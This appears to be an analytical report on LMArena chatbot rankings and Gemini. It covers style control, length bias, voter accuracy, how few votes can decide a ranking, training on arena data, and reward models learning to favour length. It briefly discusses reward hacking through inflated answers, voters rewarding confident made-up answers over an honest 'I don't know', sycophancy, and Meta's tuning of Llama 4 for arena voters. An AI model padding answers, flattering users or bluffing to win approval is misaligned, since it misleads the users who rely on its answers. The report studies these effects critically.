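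In these close battles, the identities of the competing models alone predicted the winner 53% of the time. Liu's conclusion that formatting "decides the winner" when models are evenly matched is too strong. Liu chose these battles because the models were evenly matched, so their identities could hardly have predicted the result. An accuracy of 58.5% is also weak, and leaves most of the outcome to the content of the answers and to chance.

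In Liu's regression, the coefficient for word count was 76% lower in close battles than in the full data. In uneven battles, the better model often also writes the longer answer, so part of the effect of ability appears as an effect of length. This probably explains much of the apparent effect of length in the full data. The arena's method reduces the problem by giving each model its own score, which Liu's regression did not do.

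*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' scores predict. The proposed explanation is that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. The effect was stronger for models whose answers were more alike in wording and formatting.

This correction widens the 20-point gap between Exp-1121 and Exp-1114 to the equivalent of about 27 points and raises the leader's expected win rate from 53% to 54%. The correction is small, but it affects the comparison a developer makes when choosing between checkpoints.

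### Whether longer answers are simply better

All of these studies are observational. The researchers recorded how long answers were and which ones won, but did not vary length while keeping everything else the same. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to be right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 battles, Gemini won half when the answers were equally long and 56% when its own was twice as long. Voters may have been impressed by length, or Gemini may have written twice as much on the questions where it could provide information that its opponent couldn't. The votes and the coefficient would be the same in both cases, but in the second, style control would take away points that Gemini had earned.

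Huang and colleagues report an extreme case in which one of their assistants gave a median answer of 61 tokens in the first round and trailed NVIDIA's reference model by 207 points after style control. After further training, its median answer was 508 tokens and it trailed by 35 points. Style control was supposed to remove the effect of length, yet the model still gained 172 points. The longer answers were probably much better, because 61 tokens often leave no room for what the user asked for. Style control may also have removed too little of the length effect, if one coefficient cannot capture such a large change.

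In the same experiment, the adjusted ranking differed sharply from what voters chose. In a set of 65 battles, NVIDIA's model won 39 and the best of the agents' models won 18. After style control, their overall scores were nearly tied, at 1,061 and 1,054. The ordinary score is the better guide to which of the two people prefer. The adjusted score estimates what would happen if the models wrote alike, and it is only as good as the assumption that length and formatting add no value. That assumption is wrong for a packing list or a set of instructions, because a list is easier to use than a paragraph.

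Waiting time shows the risk of reading such coefficients as causes, because Scale and Caoui gave plausible but almost opposite explanations of its effect. Scale found that voters favored answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people associate a wait with careful thought. Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to the models' slower responses. This was a guess, since his data contained no loading times.

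Researchers could settle much of this by taking one answer, writing a longer version with the same facts and a version without formatting, and showing voters randomly chosen pairs. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind.

Style control can also adjust too little, because it accounts for only the four features. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound. One answer points out that the plan underestimates its costs, and another of the same length and formatting calls the plan brilliant. If the voter prefers the praise, style control doesn't correct for that. It also doesn't correct for a voter preferring a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one.

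Caoui's results suggest that voting may reward overconfidence. Voters strongly disliked tentative answers, including those with phrases such as "This might help" and "I don't know". Sometimes they were probably right, because constant hedging makes a model tiresome and not much use. But an honest "I don't know" will also lose votes to a made-up answer unless the voter checks.

The evidence on flattery is more limited. Liu found no significant effect for a "sycophancy score", one of the 11 features, and concluded that "flattery doesn't predict Arena wins". A score based on surface features of the text might detect "Great question!" but is unlikely to detect a model agreeing with a user's mistake, which does more harm. Chen and colleagues' labels have the same limitation, since an answer can be sycophantic in a calm, neutral tone or honest in an enthusiastic one.

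### What a fall in rank shows about a developer

Exp-1114 fell after adjustment because it had benefited more from length and formatting than some of its close rivals had. Google had not necessarily lengthened the answers to win votes. It might have found that its own users wanted more detail. Ordinary post-training could also have lengthened the answers if the people whose choices trained the reward model preferred longer ones. A model trained only to explain its reasoning would also write more.

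A model can keep its rank after adjustment even if its developer chose it to win votes. The two 1.5 Pro experiments stayed second, but Google could have chosen them for a tone that voters liked, which the adjustment would not have corrected for. Establishing intent would require knowing what Google measured when it chose between checkpoints, and whether it ever released a version that scored higher in the arena but lower on Google's own accuracy tests.

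Before the default changed in May 2025, longer answers could raise a model's headline rank. Since then, the arena has subtracted the average benefit of length, so padding answers gains a model little or nothing, and may even lower its score if voters find them tedious. The arena still does not adjust for warmth or confidence, so a developer that wanted to please voters in 2026 would have more reason to work on tone than on length.

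## Whether arena rank agreed with other tests

Some of the Google models that led the arena did worse on tests with right answers, as we would expect if they led only because they pleased voters. But a Gemini model has also led such a test while arena voters preferred its competitors, which chasing votes can't explain.

### From Exp-1114 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Beebom's *Google’s Experimental Gemini Model Tops the Leaderboard, But Stumbles in My Tests* reports that Exp-1114 solved one of a journalist's four puzzles in November 2024, when the model shared first place. It correctly found no "q" in "vague", but it counted two r's in "strawberry". Asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it put the eggs on top of the bottle. It also missed a riddle about brothers and sisters in which the numbers work only if the speaker is female. At least one of OpenAI's o1 models answered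 each puzzle correctly.

Arena voters still preferred Exp-1114 to o1-preview in 56% of battles between the two models. Four puzzles, some of them known for stumping chatbots, are a poor guide to a model's general ability, and few people need a chatbot for tasks like counting letters. At most, the test shows that a model could top the arena and still fail at simple logic.

Google's arena leads in 2025 had more support from other tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March, Google also claimed the lead on common benchmarks, although its own model card put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead on a software engineering test. Scale AI's voters later ranked 2.5 Pro first too, before the adjustment for response length, but that ranking is also based on preferences.

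A better comparison is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results from about ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. In July 2026, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) wrote in *谷歌Gemini跌出全球排名前十* ("Google's Gemini falls out of the global top ten") that Gemini's position on the index was very different from the year before, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were Google's flagships. The article doesn't include ranks for 2025.

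Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, did better on the index than with voters. When it came out in February 2026, it scored 57 on the index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (53) and GPT-5.2 (51), and led six of the ten tests. But it was only seventh in the arena's coding ranking, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a DeepLearning.AI article. If Google had been trading ability for votes, the model should have done better with voters than on the index.

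### July 2026

By July 22, 2026, Google had no model in the index's top ten, but a day later it had two in the top ten of the arena's text ranking. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro eighth and Gemini 3 Pro ninth. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google had released two days earlier, was twelfth. 钛媒体's headline was therefore true of the index but not of the arena's text ranking.

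The two rankings test different things. The index gives a lot of weight to agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and Artificial Analysis calls this a historically weak area for Gemini. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work on a computer's command line, 3.1 Pro scored only about 4%, while Gemini 4 Argon later scored 57%. A visitor who asks the arena for a wedding toast would not see a weakness in agent work.

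Artificial Analysis also replaces its tests as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and 30 in September, presumably because the newer tests were harder. Harder tests can reveal differences between models that perform similarly on ordinary chat questions. In the text ranking, 3.1 Pro fell only from third in April to eighth in July.

### Gemini 4

In the autumn of 2026, Google returned to the top of more than the text ranking. The table compares its two leading models on three measures.

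| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Arena text ranking, November 22 | 2nd (1,520 points) | 1st (1,527 points) |
| Arena agent ranking, late November | 11th | 4th |
| Artificial Analysis index, September version | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra | — |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 (October) | 50 | 59, 1st |

Argon's 53 and Carbon's 59 come from different versions of the index. According to Artificial Analysis, Carbon is nine points ahead of Argon on version 5. That is a clear improvement, but people chatting with the two models in the arena could hardly see it, and Carbon leads there by only seven points.

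OpenAI's Arena rank also differed from its test results. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the index in September, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of Arena's text ranking on November 22. The fifteenth model had 1,493 points, so GPT-6 Astra was at least 27 points behind Argon.

The arena launched an agent ranking in June 2026. Unlike the text ranking, it estimates how much a session improves when a given model runs it, using signals from real sessions such as whether people download the finished files, complain, retry or have to correct the model. In mid-November Carbon was third with an improvement of 17%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 20% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 30%, IT之家 reports. By late November Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was second and Carbon fourth, according to 杨. Fable 5.2 still led, although it was eighth in the text ranking.

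Either the task or the switch from votes to behavior could explain this reversal. The arena's web development ranking helps to separate the two because it also uses votes. Fable 5.2 led that ranking in mid-November with 1,838 points, and Carbon was fourth with 1,768. Voters preferred Claude for finished web pages but Gemini for chat answers, so the task matters even when the method is the same.

Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on two other tests of practical work. It was narrowly behind on a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*, and scored 59 against 62 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents. On Artificial Analysis' test of office work, it trailed several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 24th in the arena's text ranking that month.

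Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In October Argon's rate was 4% and Carbon's 11%, the two lowest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. This is close to the opposite of what one would expect if Google had tuned these models mainly to charm voters, which would tend to produce confident wrong answers and showy presentation. Caoui found that arena voters dislike tentative answers, so admitting ignorance probably lost Argon votes, but it still led the ranking.

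Argon also had a low score for presentation in the office test, even though it met more of the graders' requirements than any earlier model. Carbon scored 293 points higher on presentation but gained almost nothing in the arena. These results make it unlikely that Gemini 4 led through bluff or polish alone, although office documents differ from chat answers and Google could still have picked both models partly for their arena scores.

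### Whether voters choose correct answers

Surge AI published the lowest estimate of voters' accuracy, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 arena votes it reviewed. In one of those votes, the winning answer called a 9-inch round cake pan equal to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. The losing answer correctly explained that the round pan holds less. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer placed correctly.

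Surge AI says only that it analyzed the votes itself. It does not say how it picked them, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see the original vote, or whether they could call a tie, all of which a reader needs to know. The company also has an interest in the result because it sells expert ratings of AI answers and runs rival leaderboards. One of these, on following company policies at work, appears on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, and Argon is fifth on it.

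Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is hard to accept as an error rate for the whole arena. If its reviewers could choose only A or B, they would disagree with random votes half the time, so a 52% rate would imply that arena votes contain no information. But random votes would give every model the same score, and arena scores span more than 200 points. Surge AI may have looked mostly at close battles, or its reviewers may have called many ties. In either case, some of the disagreement would come from questions on which two careful people can differ.

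The fact-checking study by Chiang and colleagues, in which Berkeley students agreed with most of the votes, is more informative because its method is known. But every battle in it paired GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, so the better answer was probably often obvious. Choosing between two leading models in 2026 is harder, because both answers usually look competent and the mistakes are less visible. No comparable study has established how accurate votes are in battles between Gemini and its closest rivals.

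Voters are consistent over time about which of two models they prefer, even as they become harder to satisfy. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* used 1.26 million votes to follow pairs of models that never changed. During 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by almost 2 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same. This consistency doesn't show that the preferred answers are correct, because voters could keep choosing answers that make the same appealing mistake.

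Careless votes are a separate problem. If a tenth of all votes are random, a model that should win 60% of its battles will win 59%, and its lead will shrink from 70 points to 63. The order mostly survives if the carelessness affects all models equally, but it can change when models are close together or when the bad votes fall unevenly. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an early arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models it tested moved by up to five places.

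### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. In a dataset of 57,477 arena votes, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place.

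In both of these votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry fit compares each result with the predicted probability of winning. A model that loses when it had a 95% chance of winning falls short by 0.95, compared with 0.5 if it had a 50% chance, so the loss pulls its score down almost twice as strongly.

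The number of deletions varied widely between rankings.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues think its ranking is more robust than the arena's because of its questions and expert judges. The judges can't be the whole reason, since the ranking was nearly as robust when AI models were the judges. MT-bench also covered only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

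The study searched for the worst possible deletions, and nobody would lose exactly those two votes by accident. Its result mainly confirms that the two versions of GPT-4 were tied. Percentages of all votes also make a large ranking look more fragile than it is, because most votes have little to do with the leaders. In mid-November, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon was four points ahead of Argon and had 4,273 votes. Deleting one win from an even match lowers a model's score by about 347/n points, where n is its number of votes. For Carbon that is 0.08 points, so it would take about 50 deletions to put it behind Argon. Those deletions would be 0.0005% of the votes in the ranking, but more than 1% of Carbon's own.

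In the November 22 ranking, only six points separated fifth place from tenth, and Claude models held all of those places. When models are this close, two good tests can easily put them in a different order. That can explain why Claude Opus 5.5 is fifth on one list and second on another, but not how a model that scored 4% on a command-line test stayed in the arena's top ten.

### The case for asking people

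Users keep submitting new prompts to the arena, so it doesn't need the upkeep that fixed tests do. Artificial Analysis has had to keep revising its index, and version 5 was the first to rely mostly on private questions. Fixed tests can also fail to measure what people care about. *Computer Agent Arena*, which collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, reports that existing benchmarks differ substantially from user-driven evaluations.

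Preference rankings that cover a wide range of models also agree reasonably well with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French site's unadjusted ranking with several such tests, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.72 with Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, 0.75 with a set of hard science questions, and about 0.4 with two coding tests. It was 0.79 with LMArena's ranking, only slightly higher than with the science questions.

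Some reported figures are much higher, but they are easier to achieve. *CHARM* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites a 98% correlation between the arena and AlpacaEval, in which an AI model judges answers to a fixed set of prompts. This shows that an AI judge can predict what voters will like, but it doesn't test whether those voters are right.

A high correlation across many models can also hide large disagreements about a few. On the French site in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th, below the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (4th) and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (5th). On Epoch AI's index, 3.1 Pro scores 155 and 2.5 Flash scores 140. Adjusting for style did not correct the order. French voters may have asked questions that all three models could answer and chosen the answer they found more pleasant to read.

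For many requests, it makes sense for people to vote for the answer they prefer. A speech for a colleague's retirement party has no single correct version, and the person giving it is the best judge of which draft sounds right. Someone who wants a chatbot for this kind of writing will learn more from arena rankings than from scores on a science exam. The argument is weaker for medical or tax questions, which people ask because they can't judge the answer themselves.

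Surge AI's alternative is Antidote, a leaderboard on which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers. The company says Antidote rewards the answer that "leaves you better off a month later". A doctor's grade for an answer about drug doses is worth more than a stranger's vote, but it is still a prediction, because the doctor judges the text and doesn't see what happens to the user in the following month.

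## How arena data and scores can enter training

Arena voters' preferences matter more if they shape Gemini's training as well as its ranking. This could happen in three ways. Google could train a model on arena visitors' prompts and votes. It could train a reward model on other people's choices, which may resemble those of arena visitors. Or it could compare versions of a model by arena score and keep the training recipe that produced the highest-scoring one. Google has confirmed that it used arena prompts for Gemma 2, one of its open models, and that it trains Gemini partly on human preferences. It has not said whether those preferences include arena votes, or whether it chooses recipes by arena score.

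### Training on prompts and votes

A developer that runs its own model receives the prompts arena visitors send to it, but doesn't see the other model's answers or the votes. It gets those only from the battles the arena publishes and the sample the arena shares with developers.

A developer can use the prompts even without the votes. It can have its strongest model answer each one and train a new model to imitate those answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It can also have the new model answer the prompts and use a reward model to grade the results. With the votes, the developer also has pairs of answers in which voters preferred one to the other, the data it needs to train a reward model.

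Arena data can help a developer that never trains on it directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two examples: a developer can study what visitors ask and adjust its training mix to match, or it can generate many prompts similar to a few from the arena. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena welcomed both the use of arena data and private testing.

### How much data Google received

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates each company's share of the arena data from the number of battles its models took part in. Each battle sends a request to two models, so about 3 million votes correspond to about 6 million requests. Google received 19.2% of the data, or roughly a million requests, and OpenAI received 20.4%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under a restrictive license, received 29.7% between them, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

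LMArena objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The study's other well-known number is Google's peak of 34%, the largest share of one day's battles in which a single Google model appeared. The model was the private variant enigma, on January 31, 2025. That day's sample had only 152 battles, so the true share could have been anywhere from 27% to 42%. The researchers also picked each company's highest day, which makes an overestimate more likely. OpenAI's peak was also 34%, for GPT-4.5, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%.

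None of Google's public models had a rate above 11% on any day in the sample, so the high rates came from private testing. On January 31, enigma, goblin and two public Google models gave at least 106 of the 304 answers, more than a third. Cohere's share of the prompts also rose when it entered private variants for the study, from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this is more pleasant for visitors. It also shows new models more often. These policies are sensible for a website and do not single out Google, but they send the most data to companies that already lead the ranking and often enter new models, as Google did in early 2025.

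### How useful old prompts are

Old prompts are most useful if new visitors ask the same things. The researchers measured how often prompts repeated in 197,217 single-turn conversations that the arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month eliminated 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, and 9% reappeared in the same or nearly the same words.

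Memorizing good answers to arena prompts would gain a developer little. More than 90% of December's prompts did not come back, although the share that did is high for a test that is supposed to be new every day. The arena also discards many votes on its most common prompts, so the requests a developer could most easily prepare for count the least.

Knowing what kinds of requests to expect is probably more useful. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A company that received a steady stream of requests would have seen this early and could have improved its model's Russian. Visitors also have unusual interests. An early sample of 33,000 arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

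Google needs this information less than most companies do. The Gemini app had 400 million users by mid-2025, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, so Google had a much larger source of data on what people ask chatbots. A million arena requests would mainly show how arena visitors differ from Google's own users.

### An experiment with arena data

To measure the value of arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on about 166,000 examples each. The share of examples from arena battles was 0% for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

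All three copies then took ArenaHard, a test of 500 difficult English prompts from the arena. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Same win rate in arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 205 behind Llama | 66.5% |
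| 30% | 42.7% | 51 behind | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 1 behind | 65.9% |

The conversion into points uses the arena's formula and assumes human voters would agree with GPT-4o. If they did, arena data would raise this model's score by about 200 points, and three quarters of the gain would come from the first 30%.

LMArena rejected that assumption. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, GPT-4o, with no human votes, so the study's headline gain of 112% is not a gain in the arena. This is correct, because the figure is the relative increase in the ArenaHard win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The study used ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models with one another. It doesn't show that when a developer trains one model on arena data, human voters will favor the model's answers as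 much as GPT-4o does.

The researchers also concluded that the gains were specific to the arena because MMLU scores did not improve, but MMLU is a poor test of this. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in the first stage of training, so neither mix of examples was likely to change its MMLU score much. The copy trained on the most arena data also scored higher on MMLU than the one trained on 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arena data steadily crowds out knowledge. A second test of open-ended answers, using prompts from another source, would have been more informative.

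Part of the gain may have been a real improvement. Many arena battles include answers from models far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model, and a small model that learns to imitate those answers will give better ones. The experiment is good evidence that arena data can help a weak model with arena-style requests, but the size of the gain can't be applied to Gemini, which started out much stronger and had already gone through extensive post-training.

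### How a reward model learns to like length

Voters' tastes can reach a chatbot even if its developer never touches arena data, because the people whom developers pay to compare answers may like much the same things. A reward model learns from these raters' choices to give each answer a score r, usually with the Bradley–Terry model again:

P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

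The arena uses the formula to score whole chatbots, while a reward model scores single answers.

The raters' choices don't show why they preferred an answer. Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time, perhaps because longer answers more often include what they were looking for. A reward model can detect length more easily than correctness. If it learns only length, it fits the choices best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above the shorter one.

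Reinforcement learning then turns this small preference into a habit. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began. In the ideal case, the chatbot ends up giving each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/β)

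where β is the strength of the penalty. Imagine that the chatbot is equally likely to write a short or a long answer at first. If β is 1, it will end up writing the long one 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot writes the long answer 98% of the time. The raters had only a mild preference, but the trained chatbot almost always acts on it.

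The bias toward longer answers can get worse during training, because raters may only have compared 200 words with 300. The reward model then has no data showing that 1,000 words would be tedious, so it may score such an answer higher still. As the chatbot's answers grow, training compares long answers with even longer ones and keeps favoring the longer ones.

Researchers have seen both steps in practice. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, although the training data did not explicitly favor long answers. Length therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on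 ArenaHard prompts.

The second paper also describes how to improve a model's answers without making them much longer, by scaling the reward according to answer length. With this change, the model's ArenaHard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only seven tokens.

Other remedies have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of two ways to weaken the link between length and reward, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. The paper mainly argues that when developers suppress one bias, training exploits another, which could be a preference for answers that agree with the user.

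### A test with real voters

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), several of whom also built the arena, tested how the choice of reward model affects the arena score of a model trained with it. They took 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from arena battles and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics, and had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each. Nine reward models each scored all the answers, and the researchers used each set of scores to train a separate copy of Llama to favor the higher-scoring answers.

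In September 2024 they entered the nine copies in the arena under neutral names, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 1,178. Five of the copies scored higher, with the best reaching 1,216, and the other four scored between 1,172 and 1,176. All nine had trained on the same arena prompts, so the prompts alone were not enough to raise a copy's score, and the result depended on the reward model.

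A gain of 38 points means winning about 55% of battles against the original model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, nearly nine times the size of the small model, scored 1,228 in the same test. Training with a good reward model and a few thousand prompts closed three quarters of the gap between them. It seems unlikely that the small model also acquired three quarters of the larger one's additional knowledge.

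Frick and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which reward models would work. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with individual arena votes, with a correlation of up to 0.8. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on nine reward models, but the relationship is plausible. Among these nine, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models at the time, went with lower arena results.

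A developer that wants to rank high therefore has a reason to choose a reward model that rates responses as arena voters do. It doesn't need special access, because the researchers published 16,038 arena votes for this purpose.

They also tested reward models on questions with right answers. For comparison, they included a crude one called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just picks the longer answer. Given a right and a wrong answer from the same chatbot, it picked the right one 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. On programming problems, it did so only 31% of the time. A reward model that has learned to favor length is favoring something that voters often reward but that is no guide to correctness.

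### The score as a target

Arena scores can influence a model even if no arena data goes into its training. A post-training team makes many decisions, such as how much code to include, how strongly to penalize long answers and when to stop training. It can settle one of them by training two versions, testing both in the arena or on ArenaHard, and using the higher-scoring recipe as the starting point for the next decision.

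Best-of-N selection applies this method once, to finished candidates. If a team applies it throughout development, the gains can accumulate. If true scores vary by 15 points, as in the earlier example, choosing the better of two versions adds about 8 lasting points. Five such choices could add 40 if each new pair differs as much as the last. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, and the company could truthfully say that it had never trained on an arena vote.

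The best-known case of tuning for arena voters is Llama 4 Maverick. Meta customized one version for the arena and gave developers a different one to download. It advertised the customized version's score, 1,417, as that of an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described this version as one of many it was trying out, and that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid such entries.

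The arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. When the arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta's two versions of Maverick give a rough idea of how much tuning for voters can raise a score. The September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1,302 points in March 2025. If that is the version that beat the downloadable Maverick, Meta's customized model was at least 115 points ahead of the downloadable one and would have won about two thirds of their battles. The two Maverick versions may also have differed in other ways, but a company can evidently gain more than 100 points without a new generation of models.

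Meta has not published its training recipe, so it is unclear whether the company used arena data, a reward model that reflected voters' preferences, or repeated testing of its 27 private variants. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

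Google, by contrast, is not known to have released a different model from the one it tested, so if it tuned Gemini for arena voters, its users would have received the tuned version.

### What Google has disclosed

Google has published much more about the post-training of Gemma, its family of open models, than about that of Gemini.

| Route into the model | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Arena prompts as training data | Inferred from Google's access to them | Documented for Gemma 2 |
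| Arena votes as training data | Inferred | Inferred |
| Reward models trained on human preferences | Documented for Gemini 2.5, source of the preferences not named | Documented for Gemma 2 and 3, source not named |
| Arena score used to choose recipes or checkpoints | Inferred | Inferred |

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists human preference data among the post-training materials, along with instructions paired with answers and examples of tool use. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, and Google says it gave reinforcement learning more computing power than before. Google does not say who the raters were or whether any were arena visitors.

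The same report describes a greater focus on verifiable rewards, where a computer checks the answer, for instance by running a program against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. A pleasant tone can't make up for a wrong answer under these checks. Google also used "model-based generative rewards", in which a language model evaluates the answer. That model may share human preferences, including one for longer answers, so only part of this change makes Gemini less dependent on what people like.

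Google then says the improvements were "notably reflected" in arena scores, with 2.5 Pro gaining 122 points over 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash gaining 111 over its predecessor, before mentioning other benchmarks in the same sentence. The report's first chart also plots arena score, as its measure of performance, against price. Meta seems to have gained about 122 points by customizing Maverick, so a gain of that size would not be convincing evidence of greater ability on its own. But Gemini Pro's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with checkable answers, also rose from 30.5% to 74.2% between the same two generations.

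No Google employee appears to have said publicly that the company uses the arena as a training target, rather than just citing its scores afterward. Google does say that it works toward other public benchmarks. In the passage on long documents, it says its team targeted several difficult tests when "hill-climbing", which means making successive changes and keeping those that raise a score. The arena is not among the tests it names.

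Google uses the method, and it cares about the arena enough to quote its scores to investors. It also had nine private Gemini variants there in early 2025. Very likely, someone at Google has at some point preferred one recipe to another because it did better with arena voters. Google's publications don't show how often this happened or whether the arena ever outweighed the company's own tests.

The evidence for Gemma is more specific. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) states that post-training used "the prompts, but not the answers" from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations that LMSYS had gathered on its websites, including the arena. A larger model wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2 learned to imitate. The team used the same prompts for reinforcement learning as for fine-tuning, so the LMSYS prompts were probably used in both.

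Anyone could download this collection, and its prompts were about a year old when Gemma 2 came out, so Google gained no advantage here from its private access to the arena. The team says it chose its final recipe to make the model more helpful while limiting harmful and invented answers, and does not mention arena scores as a criterion. But it made the reward model about ten times larger than the chatbot and focused it more on conversation, especially over several turns. It also reported that the largest Gemma 2 scored 1,218 in the arena, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 1,206.

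The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists three kinds of reward used in training: reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known solutions to mathematical problems. It does not list arena data. Yet the largest Gemma 3 scored 118 points higher in the arena ranking than the largest Gemma 2, and 36 higher than the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google's own tests give little reason to expect that lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 3 scored slightly higher on a standard set of mathematics problems (89.0% against 86.5%). It scored much lower on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts (10.0% against 24.9%), and on hard science questions (42.4% against 59.1%). Arena visitors may seldom ask questions that expose these gaps, or they may have liked the way Gemma 3 wrote.

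Gemma 3 could have acquired that way of writing from another model. Its post-training relied on distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The team does not name the larger model. If Google had already trained that model to please people, Gemma 3 would have picked up some of the same habits even with no arena votes in its own training data.

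## Whether Gemini's answers became more flattering or wordy

Gemini's answers grew longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful in 2024 and 2025, while Google's models repeatedly ranked first on LMArena. In an audit of three Gemini generations, flattery rose with Gemini 2.5 and then fell with Gemini 3, although both led the rankings.

### What counts as pleasing the user

An answer can please users through its length, formatting, warmth or confident tone, or by agreeing with them. Researchers can judge all of these except agreement from the text alone, as they did in the studies of arena votes.

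Agreement is harder to measure, because the researcher has to know whether the user is right. Agreeing with someone who writes that whales are mammals is correct. Agreement or praise becomes sycophancy when the facts don't support it.

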